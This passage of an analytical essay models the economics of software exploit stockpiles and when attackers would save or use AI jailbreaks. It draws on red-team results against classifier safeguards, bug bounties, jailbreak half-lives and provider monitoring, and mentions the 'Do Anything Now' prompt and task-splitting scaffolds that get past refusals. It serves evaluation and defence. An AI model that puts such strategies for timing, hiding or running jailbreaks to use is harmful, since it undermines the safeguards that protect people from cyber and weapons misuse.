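AI also makes lost exploits cheaper to replace. At RAND's loss rate, a holder with 20 exploits spends about $81,000 a year on labour to replace 2.7 of them. If only half the exploits survived each year, replacing the ten lost would cost about $299,000 at the old cost per exploit. The holder could stay within the old budget only if that cost fell from about $30,000 to $8,100.

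Cheaper searching alone would not achieve this. If finding a flaw costs $560 and building each exploit takes 16 working days, one replacement would cost about $13,500 and ten would cost $135,000. Models that can also build exploits could bring the cost of ten below $81,000. For a government, though, cost matters less than whether suitable flaws remain to be found.

Cheap replacement changes the timing too. A holder who can buy or build another exploit by the next period, at a cost *c*, risks losing only that cost when *c* is less than the exploit's value *V*. The break-even stakes then become:

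*w*(*P* − *S*) × the smaller of *V* and *c*

With persistence at 0.5, stealth at 0.25 and a replacement cost of 1, measured in the same units as the die, the break-even point falls from 1.02 to 0.23, so the holder should use the exploit every year. Shorter lives and cheaper replacements therefore both favour earlier use, although they have opposite effects on the cost of maintaining a stockpile.

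The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* predicts that AI bug-finding will help surveillance vendors. It argues that a shortage of skilled people has so far limited the industry, and that AI will let ordinary vendors expand and new ones enter. Lower development costs would also make it harder for sanctions to put a vendor out of business. The argument gives little weight to Apple and Google using the same tools on their own code, which could shorten exploit lifetimes enough to cancel the vendors' savings.

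### Whether the flaws will run out

Matthew Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the makers will win this contest. In August 2026 he wrote that major software would probably run out of remotely exploitable bugs within two years. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) explains that companies could find and patch flaws continuously, before anyone had time to turn them into exploits. Green welcomes the better security but fears that governments would respond by demanding built-in access to people's devices.

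People who have worked in the exploit trade disagree about this. Luna Tong, who has worked for two companies that developed exploits for governments, sees a temporary gold rush for bugs that will give way to scarcity fairly soon, according to Assodigitale's *Matthew Green* (2026), an Italian summary of TechCrunch's report on the debate. An anonymous researcher with more than ten years in the business also thought defenders might gain a lasting advantage.

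Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, objected that most of the flaws people find go unreported. If he is right, public records omit most of what attackers know, and the surge in patches is weak evidence about their stockpiles. But software makers can find these flaws themselves, and AI makes them much more likely to do so. Kashfi's objection is therefore stronger for software that nobody is searching systematically than for Chrome or Windows.

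Katie Moussouris, who also criticised Gold Eagle, expects that agencies won't face a shortage for years. Low repair rates for open-source flaws and late patching on many machines support her view. She and Green could both be right about different targets, because Green's forecast is about up-to-date phones, browsers and operating systems, and old flaws in neglected machines would not help an agency get into a new iPhone.

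Other experts think AI will also help researchers find complex flaws that people would have missed, according to SC Media's *Cryptography expert*. Some consider new protections built into devices a greater obstacle than AI bug-finding. Those protections could make exploits scarce even if flaws remained plentiful.

A more basic difficulty for Green is that companies keep adding code, much of it now written by AI. A search can clear out old flaws only if people fix flaws faster than new ones appear. That seems easier in the core of a phone's operating system, which changes fairly slowly, than in the apps that run on it.

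Schneier, who worked on the Harvard study of rediscovery, predicts that the number of reported flaws will keep rising as AI models improve, then fall as few flaws are left to find. He does not claim to know when. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, also expects AI to favour defenders in the long run. He describes a change from sparse searching, in which each finder sees a small share of the flaws, to dense searching, in which most finders see the same ones. He expects a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027 because patches reach users slowly.

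Past evidence gives these forecasts limited support. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in the flaws in mature software, and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of careful review. Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw and dozens of other issues in OpenBSD, so a decline in the number of flaws found may only mean that one search method has found most of what it can.

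### Data that could settle the dispute

Software makers could estimate how many flaws remain by having two different AI systems search the same version of a program. Biologists use a similar method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the first system finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is:

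*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

If each system found 100 flaws and 50 were on both lists, the program would contain about 200. If only five were on both, it would contain about 2,000. The method underestimates the total when both systems tend to find the same easy flaws, as they did in HoF-Bench. Repeating it every few months with newer models on one unchanged version of the program would still be useful. If Green is right, the estimate should level off and the makers should be able to fix nearly everything on the lists. If the estimate keeps growing with every new model, many flaws are still left to find.

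To test Kashfi's claim, the software's maker could instead check, whenever defenders catch attackers using a zero-day, whether its own AI searches had already found the flaw or would find it in the version that was current at the time. If the searches miss most of the zero-days that attackers use, they are not reaching the stockpiles, however many other flaws they remove. Google already collects the list of exploited zero-days that such a study would need.

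The most direct evidence would come from repeating RAND's study with records from 2025 onwards, and a small sample would be enough to detect a large change. At RAND's loss rate, a holder of 20 exploits would lose seven or more in a year only about once in 80 years. If each exploit's chance of surviving a year had fallen to 50%, the holder would lose that many in 94% of years. Agencies and large vendors could therefore already tell from their own records whether the risk has grown that much, but they have good reasons to keep those records secret.

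Prices are easier for outsiders to observe but harder to interpret. A shortage of flaws should raise the price of exploits, and cheaper development should lower it. A higher price for a full iPhone chain could also come from Apple's new protections, which make chains longer. The price of a single exploit component for the same product, under the same contract terms, would be a better guide, but buyers and sellers rarely disclose it.

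## A model of when attackers would hold back AI jailbreaks

People who get past the safeguards on an AI model that can find software flaws can use the jailbreak at once or save it for later. They have a reason to wait that holders of software exploits mostly lack, because a jailbreak that still works next year may unlock a far more capable model. A stored Windows exploit gives access to much the same kind of computer next year as it does today.

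The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a small mathematical model of when attackers would hold back jailbreaks. Its author warns that people may be overestimating today's safeguards, because defenders see only the attacks that someone is willing to reveal now. The author uses "jailbreak" for both single, cleverly worded requests and scaffolds, which are programs that split a harmful task into pieces and give them to several AI agents.

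Some attackers may already have strong jailbreaks and be saving them. Others may be able to make one but see no point yet, because current models are too weak for what they want to do. The mathematical model covers only people who already have a jailbreak, but some evidence suggests that weak AI models could keep skilled people away. In a project for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents search 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5 found two previously unknown flaws worth $3,694 in total, and the search cost $3,476. A profit of about $109 per flaw would not attract many skilled criminals, but a cheaper or better model might.

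### The best time to use a jailbreak

The model has two inputs, both in months. The first is the jailbreak's half-life, *h*. A jailbreak may stop working because the developer improves its filters, because someone else finds and reports it, or because it fails on newer models. The second input, *τ*, is the time AI capabilities take to double. Its value comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Since 2023, the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days, or 4.3 months.

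If the attacker waits *Δ* months, the jailbreak still works with probability 2^(−*Δ*/*h*). The author assumes that each doubling of capabilities adds the same amount of value, so a jailbreak that would earn $100 today earns $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Counting its value today as 1, the expected value of waiting is:

*U(Δ)* = 2^(−*Δ*/*h*) × (1 + *Δ*/*τ*)

To find the best wait, compare what the attacker gains and loses by waiting slightly longer. The chance that the jailbreak works falls at a constant proportional rate of ln 2 ÷ *h* per month. Its value, if it works, grows at a proportional rate of 1 ÷ (*τ* + *Δ*) per month, which slows down because the same monthly increase is added to an ever larger total. The attacker should act when the two rates are equal:

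1 ÷ (*τ* + *Δ*) = ln 2 ÷ *h*

Solving for *Δ*, and ruling out negative waits, gives:

best wait = max(0, *h* ÷ ln 2 − *τ*)

Since *h* ÷ ln 2 is the jailbreak's life expectancy, the best wait is its life expectancy minus the doubling time. With *τ* at 4.3 months, waiting makes sense only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance the jailbreak still works then | Expected value, if immediate use is worth 1 |
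|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.78 |

With a half-life of six months, the best wait adds only about 22% to the attacker's expected gain. The attacker has a 60% chance of getting about twice as much and a 40% chance of getting nothing, and many people would prefer the certain gain. Waiting a full year would be slightly worse than acting at once. With a half-life of 12 months, the best wait adds about 90%. That is a much stronger reason to hold back, although the attacker would still probably lose the jailbreak before using it.

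The 60-month row uses RAND's median lifetime for software exploits. The author cites this figure for comparison and doesn't claim that jailbreaks last as long. The author's conclusion that attackers might hold a jailbreak for "months or years" depends heavily on the half-life, *h*. A two-year wait is best only if the half-life is about 20 months.

Capabilities actually rise in steps, when developers release new models, and each release may also make a jailbreak fail. Suppose a new model appears every 4.3 months, each adds one unit of value, and a jailbreak has a 78% chance of surviving each release, which corresponds to a half-life of 12 months. Waiting for the next model is worth 2 × 0.78, or 1.56. Waiting for the second is worth 1.83, for the third 1.90 and for the fourth 1.85. The attacker should wait for the third, which again takes about 13 months. In this version, attackers gain nothing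 by waiting between releases, so saved jailbreaks should appear soon after a launch. They would be hard to recognise, since people who have saved nothing also try to jailbreak new models at launch.

### How much the doubling time matters

METR estimates the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days for the whole series since 2019.

| Doubling time | Best wait at *h* = 6 | Gain from waiting | Best wait at *h* = 12 | Gain from waiting |
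|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (since 2024) | 5.7 months | 53% | 14 months | 159% |
| 4.3 months (since 2023) | 4.4 months | 22% | 13 months | 90% |
| 6.5 months (since 2019) | 2.2 months | 4% | 11 months | 43% |

At a half-life of 12 months, the choice of estimate for the pace of AI progress changes the best wait by less than four months, but it changes the gain from waiting by a factor of almost four. An attacker who was unsure about that pace would therefore know roughly when to act, but not whether waiting was worthwhile.

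These estimates are an imperfect measure of AI progress and a worse measure of what misuse is worth. METR had measured human working times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It corrected a measurement mistake in March 2026 and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, according to its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A criminal who wants a model to write convincing fraud messages may gain little when the model can do two days of programming instead of one.

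### Attackers who prefer money now

The model has no discounting, so a dollar in seven years is worth as much as a dollar today. With the annual discount factor of 0.9 that Axelrod and Iliev used for zero-day exploits, the best wait falls from 13 to 11 months for a half-life of 12 months, and from 82 to 45 months for a half-life of 60 months. Discounting matters most for long-lived jailbreaks, because their holders would otherwise wait longest.

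Some attackers are much less patient. If an attacker values a gain next year at half as much as the same gain today, a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months is worth saving for about four months, as if its half-life were six months. A criminal group may also have rent and staff to pay. Hultquist told Help Net Security that criminals do best to use zero-days rapidly, and the same may be true of jailbreaks they use for extortion. Long waits are more plausible for intelligence services, which have steady budgets and can plan several years ahead.

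### How the value of misuse grows

The author acknowledges that the value of misuse might grow faster or slower than the model assumes. If it doubled whenever capabilities doubled, the expected value would be:

*U(Δ)* = 2^(*Δ*/*τ* − *Δ*/*h*)

This rises forever if *h* is greater than *τ* and falls from the start if *h* is smaller. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of six months should then wait indefinitely. After three years, the jailbreak would have a 1 in 64 chance of still working and would be worth about 330 times as much if it did, giving an expected value of 5.2. Waiting another year would be better still, so the attacker would never use the jailbreak. Since an unused jailbreak earns nothing, growth of this kind can justify waiting only if it eventually ends.

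The attacker acts sooner if the value levels off. If it grows as in the original model but stops at three times today's value, after two doublings, the best wait is 8.6 months whether the half-life is 12 months or 60. Such a limit seems likely in cyberattacks, because software makers can use the same improving models to protect the targets.

The best measurements of how misuse value grows come from the same simulated thefts of cryptocurrency. Xiao and colleagues found that the total a model could steal doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months for later ones. If the value of misuse in general doubled every 0.7 months, any jailbreak with a half-life of more than about three weeks would be worth saving.

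These results show that the value of misuse can rise much faster than the essay assumes for a year or so, but they are a poor basis for a forecast over several years. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money in the earlier test. The later test used only 12 exploits, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with all of them, for a total of $35 million, so future models cannot raise the total much on the same set. Xiao and colleagues also found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money a contract held, which a better model does not increase.

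The assumption of steady growth has another weakness. It makes the best wait depend on which day counts as the start. At a half-life of 12 months, the attacker waits 13 months, by which time the jailbreak is worth four units and the next doubling would add only a quarter. But an attacker who applied the formula afresh on that day would count the current value as one unit again, expect it to double within 4.3 months, and wait another 13 months. A consistent plan has to fix the unit once. If today's value is already *v* units and each doubling adds one more, the best wait becomes:

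max(0, *h* ÷ ln 2 − *vτ*)

The author sets *v* at 1. Yet METR's figures rose from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is six and a half doublings. If GPT-4 was worth one unit to attackers and each doubling added another, Claude Opus 4.5 was worth 7.5 units, and only jailbreaks with a half-life of more than 22 months would be worth saving.

A defender of the essay could reply that GPT-4 was almost useless for serious attacks and that the value of a jailbreak began to rise only recently. This is plausible for cyberattacks and fits the essay's claim that many skilled attackers have stayed away until now. If so, the incentive to wait should weaken as AI systems become more useful, unless the value of a jailbreak keeps growing faster than assumed here. In the steady-growth version of the model, an attacker who finds a jailbreak a year from now should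 hold it for only about one month if its half-life is 12 months.

### Using a jailbreak more than once

The essay's model allows the attacker only one use. Many jailbreaks can probably survive several, especially if the attacker uses them sparingly, so an attacker may be able to use one both now and later. Let *b* be the chance that using the jailbreak now burns it, and *U** the expected value of saving it for the best date, where a use now is worth 1. An attacker who uses it now and, if it survives, again on that date can expect 1 + (1 − *b*)*U**. This is better than only waiting if *b* is less than 1 ÷ *U**.

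| Half-life | Use it now as well if the chance of burning it is below |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 82% |
| 12 months | 53% |
| 60 months | 13% |

A holder whose jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months should therefore keep it unused only if a single use is more likely than not to burn it. With a five-year half-life, even a modest risk of burning it is enough reason to keep it unused. The author allows for some use, writing that well-funded groups may be "at least limiting their use", but the formula doesn't estimate how much. If attackers quietly use strong jailbreaks on a few targets, defenders have some chance of catching them, and the gap between the attacks defenders see and the attacks that exist would be smaller than if attackers kept those jailbreaks unused.

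The chance of losing a jailbreak by using it also depends on the developer. The author assumes that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack, but concedes that some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well models resist attack, reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biological topics that expert-guided tests had found in Grok 4.3, but that the tests found as many or more in every other area. If a developer rarely fixes the weaknesses that attacks reveal, attackers don't have to choose between using a jailbreak now and having it later. Secrecy helps attackers most when a developer responds quickly to the attacks it sees but seldom finds jailbreaks on its own.

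### Other people with the same jailbreak

The model's half-life includes a fixed chance that someone else will find the jailbreak, but in reality this chance depends on what other attackers decide. If two groups hold the same jailbreak, the first to use it may get it blocked for both, so each has a reason to act first, even if both would have preferred to wait. For a half-life of 12 months, the best wait would fall from 13 months to about five if a rival had a 5% chance each month of using the jailbreak and getting it blocked. With a 10% chance, it would fall to less than two months.

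While an attacker waits, someone else can also take the money. Four days after Xiao and colleagues' agents found one of the two unknown flaws, a real attacker independently used it to steal about $1,000. Another person, apparently with good intentions, withdrew the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. An attacker who had waited for a better model would have found both contracts empty, even with a working jailbreak.

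### Steady growth and sudden crises

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the stakes vary at random and the holder waits until they are high enough. In the essay's model, the stakes rise on a known schedule, so the attacker can choose when to attack on the day they find the jailbreak. If the stakes never change, immediate use is best in both models.

A real attacker would probably face both kinds of stakes, a combination that neither model covers. A state might expect each new model to be more useful than the last and know that a war would make any working jailbreak far more valuable. The upward trend would give the state reason to wait for higher stakes than Axelrod and Iliev's rule suggests, while a crisis could make it act long before the essay's best date.

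If attackers are waiting for more capable models, stronger attacks should appear as new models come out, and developers can prepare for each launch. If they are waiting for a crisis, there may be few attacks at launch, and many saved jailbreaks may appear at once months later. In both cases, Axelrod and Iliev's warning about calm periods also applies to AI safeguards.

### What evaluators can infer

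The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone stockpiles jailbreaks. It describes no leaked collection, no seller, and no attack that someone is known to have saved for a later model. The author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups stockpile them, but the title states this as fact. The author cites a paper on a scaffold called ARTEMIS that got past models' refusals, but this shows only that scaffolds can work as jailbreaks. The mathematics shows that attackers could have a reason to wait if their jailbreaks last long enough.

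Even so, the argument changes how much a lack of attacks should reassure an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody has a strong jailbreak for a model. If anyone who had one would use it, and defenders would notice 80% of the time, a year with no detected attack lowers the probability to 17%. If holders usually wait, so that defenders would notice only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Because it falls in both cases, a quiet year is still evidence against a stockpile, though weaker evidence than it seems.

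This weakens conclusions drawn from ordinary users' attempts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than normal conversations and did not become more complex over time, and that models' replies became less toxic. The drop in toxicity is reasonable evidence that safeguards improved against the attacks people were trying. The paper also infers that there are natural limits on how sophisticated jailbreaks can become. The data cannot establish this, because skilled attackers who were waiting or had not yet started would be missing from those conversations.

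Visible attacks can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for dangerous biological requests but only about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Screenshots of toxic replies on social media are therefore weak evidence about the protections the developer worked on hardest.

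Evaluators can avoid the problem of hidden attacks by attacking the model themselves, since their results then don't depend on when anyone else chooses to act. The FAR.AI speaker's team had jailbroken every model it had tried, although one took more than seven hours. But the testers' skill and budget limit what these tests can find. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, searches guided by experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random searches did in the two models where any were found. Neither method found one in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Such a result gives a minimum cost for an attacker who uses the same methods, but an attacker with a better method might spend less.

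Developers could also test the essay's claim directly by keeping old models, with the safeguards they had at the time, and trying newly discovered jailbreaks on them. If a strong jailbreak first appears after a launch and fails against every earlier model, its maker cannot have been saving a working jailbreak. If it works against a year-old model, someone may have held it back or may have found it only recently. To tell which, developers would need messages or files showing when the attacker first had it.

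## What jailbreaks cost to find and how long they last

The formula for when to use a saved jailbreak depends on the jailbreak's half-life. Someone holding one would also want to know what a replacement would cost and what a legal buyer would pay today. Developers, government testers and bounty programmes have published figures on cost and price, but much less on how long jailbreaks last.

### Anthropic's test of January 2026

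Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate programs that watch a conversation and block it if it seems to involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions of the system. Participants in a bounty programme attacked each version, for top payments of $25,000 to $35,000. They had to find one method for getting the model to answer eight forbidden questions. An answer passed if it met at least half as many marking criteria as an unprotected model's answer. A jailbreak that passed on six or more questions counted as high-risk.

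| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with two classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

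Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version. One found a high-risk jailbreak after 30 hours, and nobody passed on all eight questions.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as zero universal jailbreaks. That is correct only if "universal" means working on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues also give a looser definition, which only requires a jailbreak to work consistently on a majority of the questions in a field. The one high-risk find would probably meet it.

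Finding only one high-risk jailbreak also doesn't show that the final version was much stronger than the others. At the oldest version's rate, participants would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third version's rate, they would have found one or none almost half the time. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty results alone made it look safer than it was.

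### Six hours for GPT-5.5

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried to break the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI reported that the Institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak.

| | Anthropic's test | The Institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Bounty participants, paid by result | Government specialists who regularly attack AI models |
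| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Standard for success | Detailed answers to all eight questions | Forbidden content for every question OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks by AI agents |
| What the hours measure | Everyone's work, including failed attempts | The work behind one successful attack |
| Result | None in 1,736 hours | One in 6 hours |

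The hours are not directly comparable. The closest match for the Institute's six hours is the 30 hours that Anthropic's one successful participant reported, although that jailbreak did not work on every question. That comparison gives a fivefold gap rather than one of almost 300 times.

The subject of the request probably explains part of the remaining gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse, the area where developers have concentrated their defences. Subjects with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block. A strict cyber filter would obstruct security staff, who ask many of the same questions as attackers.

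Access can matter as much as skill. OpenAI's account of the April test does not describe what the Institute could see. When the Institute tested GPT-5.6 a few months later, it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it learned immediately how the classifiers had judged each attempt, none of which real attackers can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, with this access, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Anthropic's participants could send requests to the protected model and, in the later tests, had sample questions with marking schemes.

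Neither result therefore shows how much effort a typical attacker would need. The Institute's time is closer to what a well-prepared team with inside information would need, and someone without that information might need far longer. Anthropic's result shows that many motivated outsiders failed, but the most skilled may not have taken part. Even if the successful participant had received the full $35,000, that would have been about $20 for each hour the whole group worked.

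### Changes in the time needed

The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the time this took has varied widely. Jailbreaking one leading model for biological misuse took ten minutes, while jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The testers used an already public attack on the earlier model but needed a new one for the later model.

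CNAS reports a similar result for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The Institute developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The extra time matters because carrying out a cyberattack with a model usually takes more than one forbidden answer.

The time the Institute's team needs to find a jailbreak is only a rough measure of safeguards, as its researcher acknowledges in *State of Jailbreaks*. His team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve. If the team needed six hours a year ago and still needs six hours today, the safeguards have probably become stronger, because the team's attacks have improved. CNAS thinks a method the Institute developed in February 2026 has made jailbreaks easier to find, but it does not show that the Institute used this method on GPT-5.5.

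### What the hours cost

RAND's study of software exploits used a labour rate of about $100 an hour. At that rate, the Institute's six hours would cost roughly $600, the bounty participant's 30 hours about $3,000, and the whole group's 1,736 hours about $175,000. RAND's estimate for a software exploit, about $30,000, falls between the last two. The two lower figures leave out failed searches and the years of practice that make a six-hour success possible.

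Computers can do part of the search. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost at least $700,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour. That total covers several search methods and many attempts, so it is not the price of one jailbreak, but few criminals could afford a search on that scale.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. The best jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found had almost no such effect. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

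As with software exploits, a holder who can cheaply replace a jailbreak has less reason to save it. Suppose that using a jailbreak raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. If a new one costs $600, the expected loss from each use is $300, and almost any serious use is worth that. If a new one costs $175,000, the expected loss is $87,500. Holders are therefore most likely to save jailbreaks that work on the best-defended models and subjects.

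A team that can find a new jailbreak within hours has little reason to store any particular one. It has more reason to keep its search method secret, because the method may still work after the developer has fixed every jailbreak found so far. The Institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest that this can happen.

### Bounties and their terms

Since July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) has offered $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak of the company's biological safeguards. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

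OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got its model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for only five questions, and OpenAI then doubled the reward. Stronger safeguards could explain these changes, but so could a wish to attract better researchers.

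Anthropic also runs a standing programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, to collect universal jailbreaks of its classifiers and give people one place to report jailbreaks that are already public. The company has opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

The bounties are small compared with the prices of stolen exploit components, which averaged up to $500,000 each in the Williams case, but they are legal income and they reward speed. OpenAI's April offer paid only for the first full success. The programme stopped covering GPT-5.5 after 27 July, so someone who had saved a jailbreak that worked only on that model would have lost the chance of a reward, even if the jailbreak still worked.

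A bounty can also be worth more than saving a jailbreak for later. With a half-life of 12 months, a saved jailbreak is worth 1.9 times what it would earn today, according to the formula. A holder who cared only about money should therefore take the $50,000 bounty unless an immediate attack would earn more than about $26,000. The risk of prison makes the bounty more attractive. The bounty is unlikely to tempt an intelligence service, which wants the access itself.

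The confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's April programme covered every prompt, reply, finding and message. Secrecy keeps a working jailbreak from spreading before OpenAI can fix it. It also keeps other developers from checking whether the same jailbreak works on their models, and prevents outsiders from learning how long a fix took. Software researchers, by contrast, can usually publish a flaw about 90 days after reporting it.

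### How quickly developers repair jailbreaks

Four private testing organisations got access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 9 July. OpenAI says it had mitigated all their findings by then, so no pre-launch repair took longer than 36 days. Software makers in the Zero Day Initiative's records typically need about 100 days to fix a flaw.

Repairs may take longer after release than just before a launch, when a developer has unusually strong reasons to work fast and no customers yet whose work a hasty repair could disrupt. OpenAI has a rapid response team for repairs after release, but its system card gives no repair times.

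A repair can also be hard to verify. After the Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed them several times. The Institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the Institute had reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

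OpenAI reports that an attacker using the best jailbreak from its automated search could still complete 10% of the cybersecurity tasks with an early version of the safeguards running, and 0% after further changes. This shows that OpenAI can block a jailbreak it knows in full, but it is little evidence of how long one it doesn't know about would keep working.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A jailbreak that someone has reported is therefore unlikely to keep working unchanged on OpenAI's next model. A secret jailbreak is not in the test set, but it may still fail, because OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February.

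Even public jailbreaks can last. The jailbreak that took ten minutes in the Institute's comparison worked against a leading model whose developer had not blocked a known attack. The Institute also found recent systems open to basic, widely available jailbreaks. How long a jailbreak lasts therefore depends heavily on the developer, and an average across developers would mislead someone who held a jailbreak for only one developer's systems.

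Early jailbreaks often spread as texts that people copied from one another. CNAS's example, a prompt called "Do Anything Now", comes from a 2024 study of online jailbreak prompts by Shen and colleagues. Such records can show how long people shared a prompt, but that is a poor measure of how long it worked. People may keep sharing a prompt after a fix has blocked it, and a private prompt may keep working without leaving a public trace. The safeguards around leading models have also changed a great deal since those early jailbreaks.

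### How to measure a half-life

None of these tests followed a set of jailbreaks over time, so they can't be used to estimate a half-life. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At that rate, a jailbreak saved for use on its newest model would have to survive a launch about every two and a half months to have a long half-life.

| Chance of surviving each launch | Half-life |
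|---|---|
| 90% | 16 months |
| 75% | 6 months |
| 56% | 3 months |
| 25% | 5 weeks |

Under the formula, waiting makes sense only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. The jailbreak would therefore need more than a 56% chance of surviving each launch, even if nothing threatened it between launches.

A developer could measure the half-life of jailbreaks with the Kaplan–Meier method, as RAND did for exploits. The developer would record the date of each new jailbreak and rerun it every month, with the same questions, on the current model and safeguards. With 40 jailbreaks and a true half-life of six months, about 20 would fail in the first six months. The 95% confidence interval would then be roughly four to nine months, narrow enough to rule out a half-life of a year.

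Measuring how long jailbreaks last is difficult mainly because developers fix the ones they know about. A study that includes reported jailbreaks therefore measures how quickly developers fix them. To measure how long secret jailbreaks last, an outside body such as the Institute would have to withhold some findings from the developer for a while, which leaves users at risk. It could reduce that risk by testing old jailbreaks on private copies of later systems, but only if nobody had used those jailbreaks to train the later safeguards.

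The study would also need a clear definition of failure. A software exploit usually either works or doesn't, but a jailbreak can stop working gradually. One that gets answers to eight questions in January may get answers to five in June, yet it still works for someone who needs only one of those five.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Four differences between jailbreaks and software flaws affect persistence (survival if unused), stealth (survival after use) and future value.

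| Difference | Persistence | Stealth | Future value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider can repair a hosted model for everyone at once | Lowers it | Lowers it | Lowers it, because no unrepaired copies remain |
| The provider sees the traffic | Lowers it if the holder runs tests | Lowers it | Little direct effect |
| Retraining can break a jailbreak by accident | Lowers it | Lowers it | Raises it if the jailbreak survives on a better model |
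| Nobody can recall open weights | Raises it | Raises it | Stops it growing with new models |

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so users don't have to install a repair. A jailbreak stops working on that model once the provider has fully blocked it, whereas software exploits such as Coruna remain useful for months or years against people who update late. Attackers can also study a software patch to learn what was wrong, and a model provider doesn't have to publish its repair. But a repair covers only one company's models, so a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may still work on the others. Providers may also leave a repair incomplete, because stricter safeguards block legitimate users. OpenAI admits that its stricter cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol can hinder such users.

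The provider can also watch people search for jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. The final system refused only 0.05% of queries in ordinary traffic. A software maker gets no such warning when someone develops an exploit on their own computer.

Long attacks are more likely to be detected. OpenAI expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange had an independent 1% chance of alerting the provider, an attack with 100 exchanges would have a 63% chance of detection, compared with 5% for an attack with five. In OpenAI's own difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 81% of the high-risk cyber material and 95% of the biological material. The rates are probably lower against good jailbreaks, which attackers design to get past such monitors. When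 a provider notices an attack, it may ban the account without working out how the jailbreak works, in which case the attacker still has the jailbreak.

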